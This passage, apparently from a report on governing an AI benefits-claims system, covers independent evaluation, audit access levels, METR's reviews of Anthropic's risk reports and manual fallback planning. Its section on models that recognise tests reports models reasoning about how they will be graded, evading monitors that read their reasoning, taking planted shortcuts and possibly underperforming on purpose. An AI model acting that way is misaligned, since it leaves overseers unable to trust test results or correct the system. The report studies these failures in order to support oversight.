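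The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in contrast, is binding. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report, within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability or within a month for a severe incident.

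Manufacturers report once, through a single platform, to the computer security response team in the country where they have their main establishment. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, though it may delay this for security reasons. Since the reports go to authorities, the benefits agency's contract should require its supplier to warn the agency as well. This duty to report concerns security, and other rules cover reporting harm caused by AI.

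### A secure system can still be wrong

If the benefits system misreads a certain kind of payslip, no attacker is involved and there may be no vulnerability to report. Even if the agency traced all its data, blocked every prompt injection and kept perfect logs, the system would still propose 300 wrong refusals a week.

Change control has a similar limit. Pinning keeps the model the same, but claimants, forms and records still change, so its results can get worse, as they did in Kopanitsa's hospitals. Regression tests can also preserve an old mistake. If the caseworkers who set the expected outcomes misunderstood a benefit rule, an update that applies the rule correctly will fail the test. Someone who did not set those outcomes has to check them against the law and the claimants' evidence.

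## Commissioning an independent evaluation

An organisation that commissions an independent evaluation has to decide what to ask, who will evaluate, who will pay, what the evaluators may see and publish, and which results would stop deployment. If it does not decide these points, the supplier probably will. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers usually give outside assessors non-public access under one-off contracts, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

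### Asking a question that a test can answer

The benefits agency could ask an evaluator how often the current version of its system, with the agency's own prompt, data and access limits, wrongly refuses a claim, and whether people with irregular earnings fare worse than others. The evaluator can answer both questions from a sample of claims, but no test can establish whether the system is safe.

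*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) discusses licensed expert bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. The paper argues that each finding should apply only to a stated version of the system, its permitted uses, the people who operate it and those it affects, and that anything the evaluators left out should also be stated. Under this rule, a good result on housing claims would not count as evidence about disability claims.

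An accurate finding can still mislead if the evaluation covers too little of the system. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a supplier might submit its best-behaved product while the agency runs a customised version with wider permissions. Someone might loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still cause harm once it can use a chain of tools. The agency therefore cannot rely on a test report about the supplier's base model.

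Evaluators can also examine how a system was built and is run. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) uses "audit" for a check of outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for a broader check that includes the process and can start earlier. Its assurance method combines interviews with everyone from managers to affected people, a rubric of good practice and a standard report. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. The same researchers designed the method and ran both trials, so this is early evidence.

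The benefits agency has good reason to include the process in the evaluation. If the caseworkers who set a test's expected outcomes misunderstood a benefit rule, the test cannot reveal their mistake, but an interviewer who asks how they applied the rule might discover it.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agency most fears a severe failure, such as a decision letter that reveals one claimant's address to somebody else. The evaluator runs n claims through the system and finds no such letter. If the true failure rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

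(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the rate of severe failures is 1 in 1,000. The agency handles 10,000 claims a week, so there could still be as many as ten severe failures a week. Lowering the limit to one a week would require 30,000 clean tests. If checking a claim takes as long as deciding one, 3,000 tests would occupy all 60 caseworkers for a week, and 30,000 would take them ten weeks.

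The calculation assumes that the evaluator draws the claims at random from those the agency will receive. Even a random sample can miss a problem in a small group. If 5% of claimants have irregular earnings, only about 150 of the 3,000 test claims will be theirs, and a clean result puts the limit for that group at 1 in 50. An evaluator concerned about that group should test extra claims from it and report the result separately. The claims also have to be independent, since 3,000 near-copies of one payslip provide little more evidence than a single copy.

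Another assumption is that the evaluator recognises every failure. If reviewers notice only half of the severe failures, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000, or 20 a week. The system must also stay the same after the test, so the agency's re-approval triggers matter here too.

Finally, the evaluator has to report every run. A system that fails once in 1,000 claims has about a 5% chance of completing a test of 3,000 without a failure. If the supplier runs the test 14 times on fresh claims and publishes the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts suspected a similar practice, "benchmaxxing", when OpenAI raised some of the published scores of its model GPT-6 Astra. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also complained that the model's system card, the technical report released with it, did not say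 how many items were in an internal hallucination test. Without that number, a reader cannot work out how precise the score is.

Common errors need a different calculation because some will appear in the test. At the agency's current error rate of 3%, a sample of 3,000 claims would contain about 90 wrong refusals. Because of sampling error alone, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 2.4% to 3.6%, or 240 to 360 wrong refusals a week.

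### Choosing an evaluator

An evaluator can be a separate organisation and still depend on the company it assesses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as the ability to judge and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests, and keep the work going over time. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access it needed had at most partial independence.

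Kenya's institute, for example, built new fraud and phishing tasks for a 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models. The benefits agency's evaluator could be in a similar position if it runs its tests on the supplier's computers, through an account that the supplier can close. It might then be unable to repeat a test that went badly.

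Personal ties also matter. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small, and that evaluators often share social circles with the staff of frontier companies and have similar ideas about which risks are important. They recommend that evaluators not assess companies in which they have a financial stake, and that evaluation firms not sell advice on fixing the faults they find. To check skill, they suggest adding unmarked simulated cases to evaluators' routine work, much as the agency can add known wrong refusals to its caseworkers' queue.

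The team evaluating an agency's benefits system should include a statistician and a security tester, as well as someone who knows benefit law and people who have made claims themselves. Few organisations have all of these people, so a lead evaluator can hire specialists as long as it remains responsible for the result.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This should give evaluators more information, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that it will also make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. They report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

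### Separating the payer from the evaluator

An evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present market for evaluations with the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors then relied on top ratings given to securities backed by risky mortgages.

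Some evaluators charge no fees. METR, a research organisation that assesses frontier models, runs on donations. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and free use of them. Taking no payment removes the incentive to please a paying customer, but METR still needs to stay on good terms with companies that can refuse access next time. Donations also might not cover evaluations of thousands of ordinary deployments.

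Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from AI companies in advance, then assign and pay a qualified evaluator for each job. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and second opinions, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

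The model for this fund is the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The audited companies fund the board through mandatory fees. US drug companies likewise pay fees towards the FDA's review of their clinical trials but do not choose the reviewers. Voluntary funds are weaker. For example, Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

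A compulsory fund would need new legislation, and the evaluators it assigned could still do poor work. The fund also has to guard against deployers who want a favourable result. The benefits agency may have promised ministers savings from automation, and its managers would be embarrassed if the system failed. Until the fund exists, the agency could ask a public audit office to choose the evaluator and set a fee that is paid whatever the result. The evaluator should report to someone other than the manager who bought the system.

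### Deciding what the evaluator can see

Evaluators with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the system's inner workings, and white-box access lets them see all of them, including the weights. Evaluators may also need documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company can support.

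| Level | Typical length | Main access | What auditors can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any deliberate concealment |
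| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box access, safety and incident records, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that relies on tampered monitoring or collusion |
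| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, including hardware and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in service. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

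The levels are for audits of whole companies, but the benefits agency has a narrower question. To measure wrong refusals, its evaluator needs only a sample of claims, the system's outputs and a reliable source of correct answers. The evaluator also needs logs, settings and interviews with caseworkers to find out why the errors happen. White-box access would help most if the agency suspected that the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

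Much of this information belongs to the supplier, and a public agency can easily lose control of it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on outside developers from FAST Enterprises to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete data on time, which impeded later audits. The benefits agency should therefore secure the evaluator's access to this information in the purchase contract. In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act offers some support by requiring providers of general-purpose models to share information with companies that build on those models.

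To protect a supplier's legitimate secrets, evaluators can work on its premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements with real penalties. Brundage and colleagues add that the supplier should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. If the supplier still withholds something important, Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to be free to report that the evidence is insufficient. The agency should treat that finding as a failure to pass, so that suppliers don't gain by withholding information.

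### Epic's sepsis alarm and Anthropic's risk report

The 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model shows that outsiders can measure how well a clinical model performs using only its alerts and the patients' outcomes. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and caught about a third of the sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18%, so the model did less than twice as well as chance.

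Every hospital that deployed the model could have run a similar check on its own records before relying on the alerts. The result came from a single centre, so it does not establish how well the model worked elsewhere, but it gave other hospitals a strong reason to check.

METR's reviews of Anthropic address a much harder question, the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses this danger. Nobody can measure it by counting catastrophes in a sample, so Anthropic argues from a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible.

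Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". An AAL-1 auditor would also have tested the models.

The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

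A commissioner can ask for two verdicts, one on whether the claim is probably true and one on whether the developer's evidence establishes it. The distinction matters because confidence based on a model's limited capabilities has to be reassessed for each stronger model.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

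METR got far more access for the August version, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its test results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

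In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set difficult hacking problems and planted an illegitimate shortcut. Another OpenAI model, Sol, took the shortcut most of the time, while Astra never did. But in about half of the runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning about how it would be graded, so its good behaviour may have been partly a response to the test. A week after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

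The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was harder to test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Evaluators who look for test awareness only in a model's written reasoning could therefore miss some of it.

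Test awareness undermines the 3/n rule because the tests no longer represent real use. Suppose a model detects that 90% of the test claims are tests and never fails on those, but handles the rest like live claims. Of 3,000 clean tests, only about 300 provide evidence about live behaviour. The upper limit on the severe failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, or up to 100 a week.

The benefits agency's best remedy is to test the model on real claims, not invented ones, where it can. When a new version processes real claims in the background, as in the staged release described earlier, it gets the same files in the same format as in live use, so little distinguishes the test from live use. The agency should then keep sampling claims after launch. Evaluators with grey-box access can also examine the model's internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, which Brundage and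 colleagues include in AAL-2. Neither approach is certain to work, so passing a test is a poor reason to remove limits on what the system can do.

### Who may publish

The contract should set the terms of publication before anyone knows the result. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of it, so publication depended on its consent. Anthropic made no redactions. After it commented, METR made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved its methodology, but kept all its conclusions.

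The terms for the November work were different. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check most of the best evidence for them.

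Deeper access can thus leave readers with less to check, though this doesn't always happen when an evaluator works with several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving different readers different versions of the evaluation report. The assessed company and the oversight body would get the full version, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. The company could dispute findings but not suppress them, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

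An agency that runs a public benefits system can usually publish the error rates, the sample sizes and the results for each group of claimants without exposing anybody's file or the supplier's code. It should withhold details of any security flaw until the supplier has fixed it.

### Deciding in advance what stops deployment

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing starts, and to report planned tests separately from anything they explored later. The agency should add its pass marks to that plan. Otherwise, managers who see a 4% error rate may decide that it was acceptable all along. The agency should also name a person who must act on the results and has the power to stop the launch.

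A strict pass mark can reject a good system. Suppose the agency will launch only if 3,000 tests produce no severe failures. A system with a true severe-failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass only about 5% of the time. However, a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fail about 26% of the time. If one failure appears, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, or 16 a week. The agency could plan a second, larger test for such cases, provided that it sets the rules beforehand and counts the first failure in the total.

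The agency should also set a separate pass mark for each group it is worried about. A system with an average error rate of 3% might wrongly refuse 20% of people with irregular earnings. In that case the agency could send those people's claims to caseworkers and launch the system for the rest.

After the supplier fixes a fault, the evaluator should retest the system and check that the fix has not caused new errors. The approval should lapse when its assumptions stop being true. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks of a change. They recommend continuous monitoring of the fast-changing parts and periodic deep reviews of areas such as governance and safety culture.

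### Who has to commission an audit

Few organisations have a legal duty to commission an independent evaluation. Illinois is the exception among US states. From 2028, its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits concerning catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations earn official status as verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers and deployers do not have to hire them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. As an incentive, companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

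The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further than Illinois by requiring very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

Kalkar and colleagues object that these measures mostly concern catastrophes and frontier companies, and neglect more common harms and the organisations that use AI. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A system that wrongly refuses 300 benefit claims a week would fall far below that threshold.

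There is a case for starting with frontier developers, because there are few of them, they can afford audits, and a fault in one of their models can affect thousands of deployers. But the Illinois audits will not measure how a particular agency's system treats people with irregular earnings. Governments can require that kind of evaluation when they buy AI systems, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for frontier AI in high-stakes sectors. The benefits agency could make an independent evaluation on its own benefit claims a condition of paying the supplier, without waiting for an audit law.

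## Preparing people to take over when the system fails

A system that has passed its evaluation can still break down, or a later check may give the agency good reason to switch it off. Claims keep arriving in either case, so the agency needs a manual fallback. That fallback depends on staff, readable records and practice, all of which automation tends to erode.

### Four responses to a failure

People can respond to a failing system in four ways.

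| Response | What happens | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A person replaces one output and the system keeps running. | A caseworker approves a claim that the system would refuse. |
| Reduced service | The system does fewer tasks, or the organisation serves fewer people. | The system approves simple claims, and caseworkers decide all those with irregular earnings. |
| Full manual operation | People do the whole task without the system. | The 60 caseworkers decide 3,000 claims a week from the files. |
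| Shutdown | The system stops, and nobody does its work. | Nobody decides any claims. |

An override is enough for a random error. If the system consistently misreads a certain kind of payslip, caseworkers would have to override the same mistake every day, so it is better to stop sending those claims to the system until the supplier fixes the fault. Full manual operation is for outages, and for faults that nobody can confine to one group of claims or fix by returning to an earlier software version.

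The choice of fallback also depends on the time available. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when automatic control of an industrial process fails, an operator can work out what is wrong and shut the process down if it can run safely for several minutes, but the response has to be automatic if the process can fail within seconds. She concluded that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A benefits agency has hours or days to respond, so lack of time does not justify operating without a manual fallback.

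### Writing the plan

The agency should first define its minimum service, the work that must continue whatever happens. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 weekly claims come from people with no other income. The agency might promise to decide those claims within five working days and to keep paying everyone whose claim it has already approved. Fifty caseworkers could decide 2,500 claims a week, so the agency could keep this promise with ten of its 60 absent.

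The plan also needs triggers, the events after which staff stop relying on the system. Some are obvious, such as a server that stops responding, but others need a numerical threshold. On a normal day the system proposes about 600 refusals, and caseworkers who catch every mistake would reject about 60 of them. The agency could switch to manual work if caseworkers reject 90 or more in a day. Chance would almost never produce that many, but a fault that doubled the wrong refusals would set off the trigger on its first day. This trigger will not work if caseworkers confirm refusals without reading the files.

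On every shift, one named person should be able to stop the system without asking a manager and should be free to act on a suspicion before the count reaches 90.

Caseworkers can take over only if they can open the files. They need a login that works when the AI system is down, and they need the original documents as well as the system's summaries. Every night, the agency could save a list of undecided claims with each claimant's contact details, the date of the claim and any sign of urgency. Hospitals prepare for computer outages in a similar way, with paper forms and read-only copies of patient records.

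Staff also need a plan for returning to normal. They should enter their manual decisions in the records before the system restarts, or it may decide the same claims again. The system can then come back in stages, as a new version would, starting with the simple approvals. Meanwhile, caseworkers should review the decisions it made after the fault began and before anybody stopped it.

### What a two-week outage does to claimants

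With the system off, caseworkers decide 3,000 of the 10,000 weekly claims, so a two-week outage leaves a backlog of 14,000. Suppose the restored system can process 12,000 a week. New claims take up 10,000 of that capacity, which leaves 2,000 for the backlog, and the agency needs seven weeks to clear it. In general:

recovery time = length of outage × (arrivals − manual decisions) ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals)

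Here each week of outage leads to three and a half weeks of recovery. If the restored system could process only 10,500 claims a week, clearing the same backlog would take 28 weeks.

Even seven weeks may be too optimistic if people still decide the refusals. Out of 12,000 claims, the system would usually propose refusing 3,600, but the caseworkers can decide only 3,000. If the rule for duplicate claims closes a fifth of those 3,600, the caseworkers could just manage the remaining 2,880.

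The order in which the agency takes the claims does not change the total amount of waiting, as long as every claim takes equally long to decide. Over the nine weeks it comes to 63,000 claim-weeks, where one claim-week is one claim waiting for one week. But the order does change who waits. If claims arrive at a steady rate, the longest delays are roughly these:

| Order | Longest delay for the 2,500 urgent claims a week | Longest delay for the other 7,500 |
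|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 10 days | 10 days |
| Urgent first, then oldest | None | 13 days |
| Newest first | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |

Taking urgent claims first spares people with no other income a ten-day delay, which could mean missed rent for someone without savings. The others wait at most three days longer than they otherwise would, so urgent-first is usually the better order. Taking the newest claims first is a bad order, but it can happen by accident if the restored system processes each day's new claims and staff add old ones only when there is room.

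Ranking claims can also harm people whose need does not show on the form. Someone may file a claim while still earning, then lose their job a week later. Claimants should be able to report a change by phone, and any claim that has waited a set time should move to the front. The ranking should rely on a few questions in the claim form, because the AI system's ranking would be unavailable during an outage. Managers also need to watch for caseworkers who pick easy claims to keep the totals up, since people with irregular earnings would then wait longest.

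By the same arithmetic, if a false alarm leads a supervisor to stop the system for one day, 1,400 claims join the backlog, and the restored system clears them in three and a half working days. The agency can tolerate this occasionally. Supervisors who expect blame for a false alarm are likely to wait too long when the fault is real.

### How reliable automation erodes skill

The central irony Bainbridge describes is that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to take over when the automation fails. By then, the operators have had little practice. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people recall knowledge less easily if they rarely need it. After years of watching a screen, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill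 than on an ordinary day.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system lacks this knowledge. Watching the system continuously doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour if very little happens.

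The problem may not show while staff who did the work before automation are still there. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would not have those skills. The benefits agency might pass a test of its fallback this year because its caseworkers once decided every kind of claim, then fail five years later with staff who joined after the system was introduced.

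Some of the most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The tool was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

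The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out almost twice as many of the studied examinations in the second period, and the patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to their usual level. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians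 lose skill after exposure to AI.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the tool, but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

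The Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using AI altogether and had time to readjust, while the Polish study tested doctors who were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up its AI tool, but less so for one whose tool suddenly fails, because its doctors would be in much the same position as those in Poland.

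If AI did cause the Polish result, regular practice without it may not be enough to maintain skills. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the tool, far more practice than most fallback plans would provide.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. At the benefits agency, each caseworker could decide two claims a week without seeing the system's recommendation. That would take 4% of their time and produce 120 independent decisions a week to compare with the system's. Most of these claims should be ones the system would approve, because caseworkers who see only proposed refusals get no practice with ordinary approvals.

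### Rehearsing with the system switched off

A rehearsal tests the plan's assumptions. The agency assumes caseworkers can each decide 50 claims a week without the system, but they may depend on its summaries more than they realise. If they manage only 40, the office will decide 2,400 claims a week, fewer than the 2,500 urgent ones. The agency would then break its promise in the first week of an outage, and after two weeks it would have a backlog of 15,200 claims.

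The agency can start small by removing 12 caseworkers' access to the system for a day. They can decide about 120 claims from the files while their usual 120 refusals wait until the next day. Including some old claims with known outcomes would show how accurate the caseworkers are as well as how fast.

Observers should record how long after the trigger the office makes its first manual decision and how long it takes to reach full speed. An office that starts within an hour may still need three days to reach full speed because half its staff have forgotten a password. If these times get longer from one rehearsal to the next, skills or records are probably deteriorating.

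A small rehearsal cannot show whether the logins, phone lines and saved list of claims will cope with 60 people at once. The whole office should therefore rehearse occasionally, although each day of rehearsal adds 1,400 claims to the backlog. At least one rehearsal should be unannounced and held with key people absent. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend investing in simulations and exercises, partly because people in a crisis misjudge more often and their attention narrows.

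Nobody can rehearse every fault, so Bainbridge advised training people in general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Some rehearsals should include a problem that the written procedure does not cover, such as a batch of claims with missing pages.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis began to stop in the road.

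Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had adopted these checks out of caution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them.

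According to Waymo's reply to the California regulator (Waymo, 2026), some traffic lights were out from about noon without notable problems. At around 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which some reports wrongly described as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all the stops were at dark traffic lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion.

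These percentages understate the effects on emergency services. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, so the same overload weakened two safeguards.

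Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, but too many needed a person at the same time.

This is hard to staff for because calculations based on average demand fail when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average ten cars need help at once, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.2% of the time, so 20 remote workers are almost always enough. Then the power fails and 200 cars request help within the same minute. If each request takes one minute, the last car gets its answer after ten minutes, and more cars will have joined the queue by then.

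Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide in March 2026, KQED reports. Hiring more would help, but the stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that staff may need to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if remote operators handle each car separately.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars need human help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests they send. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner than they did in December. Since July 2026, California law has required a faster hotline that connects emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds.

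Waymo had trouble again during a storm on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) cites Waymo's statement that it had tracked the weather and reduced its fleet in advance. The company paused the service at about 11 am. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet early left fewer cars that could get stuck, but some of those still on the road drove into water they could not cross.

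The benefits agency could face its own surge of calls. If 1,000 worried claimants call during an outage and each call lasts 12 minutes, the calls take up 200 hours, a full week's work for five caseworkers, who would otherwise decide 250 claims in that time. A recorded message and a notice on the website could prevent many of these calls. The agency should also be careful about relying on caseworkers from a neighbouring agency, because if both use the same supplier, both may need their own staff on the same day.

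### Whether standby staff cancel the savings

Managers may object that a fallback defeats the purpose of automation. Without the AI system, the agency would need 140 more caseworkers, and keeping them on standby would eliminate the staff savings.

The objection holds only if the fallback must match the normal service. The agency's minimum service needs only 50 caseworkers, whom the agency already employs to decide refusals. The extra work is mostly practice. Two unaided claims a week take 4% of each caseworker's time, and four rehearsal days a year take a little under 2% more. Together they take up the time of about three and a half caseworkers, compared with a saving of 140.

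Extra standby staff would also do little to reduce the backlog. With 20 more caseworkers, a two-week outage would leave 12,000 undecided claims instead of 14,000, and clearing them would take six weeks instead of seven. Raising the restored system's capacity from 12,000 to 14,000 claims a week would cut the recovery from seven weeks to three and a half, if the agency could find people to review the additional refusals.

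The objection is stronger where the minimum service is close to the full service. An intensive care unit, for example, cannot postpone care for 70% of its patients until next week. If an AI system allowed the hospital to cut nurses, it would need most of them back within minutes of a failure, so it could safely save much less than it first appeared. Bainbridge anticipated part of this cost when she suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

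### Article 14 and the stop button

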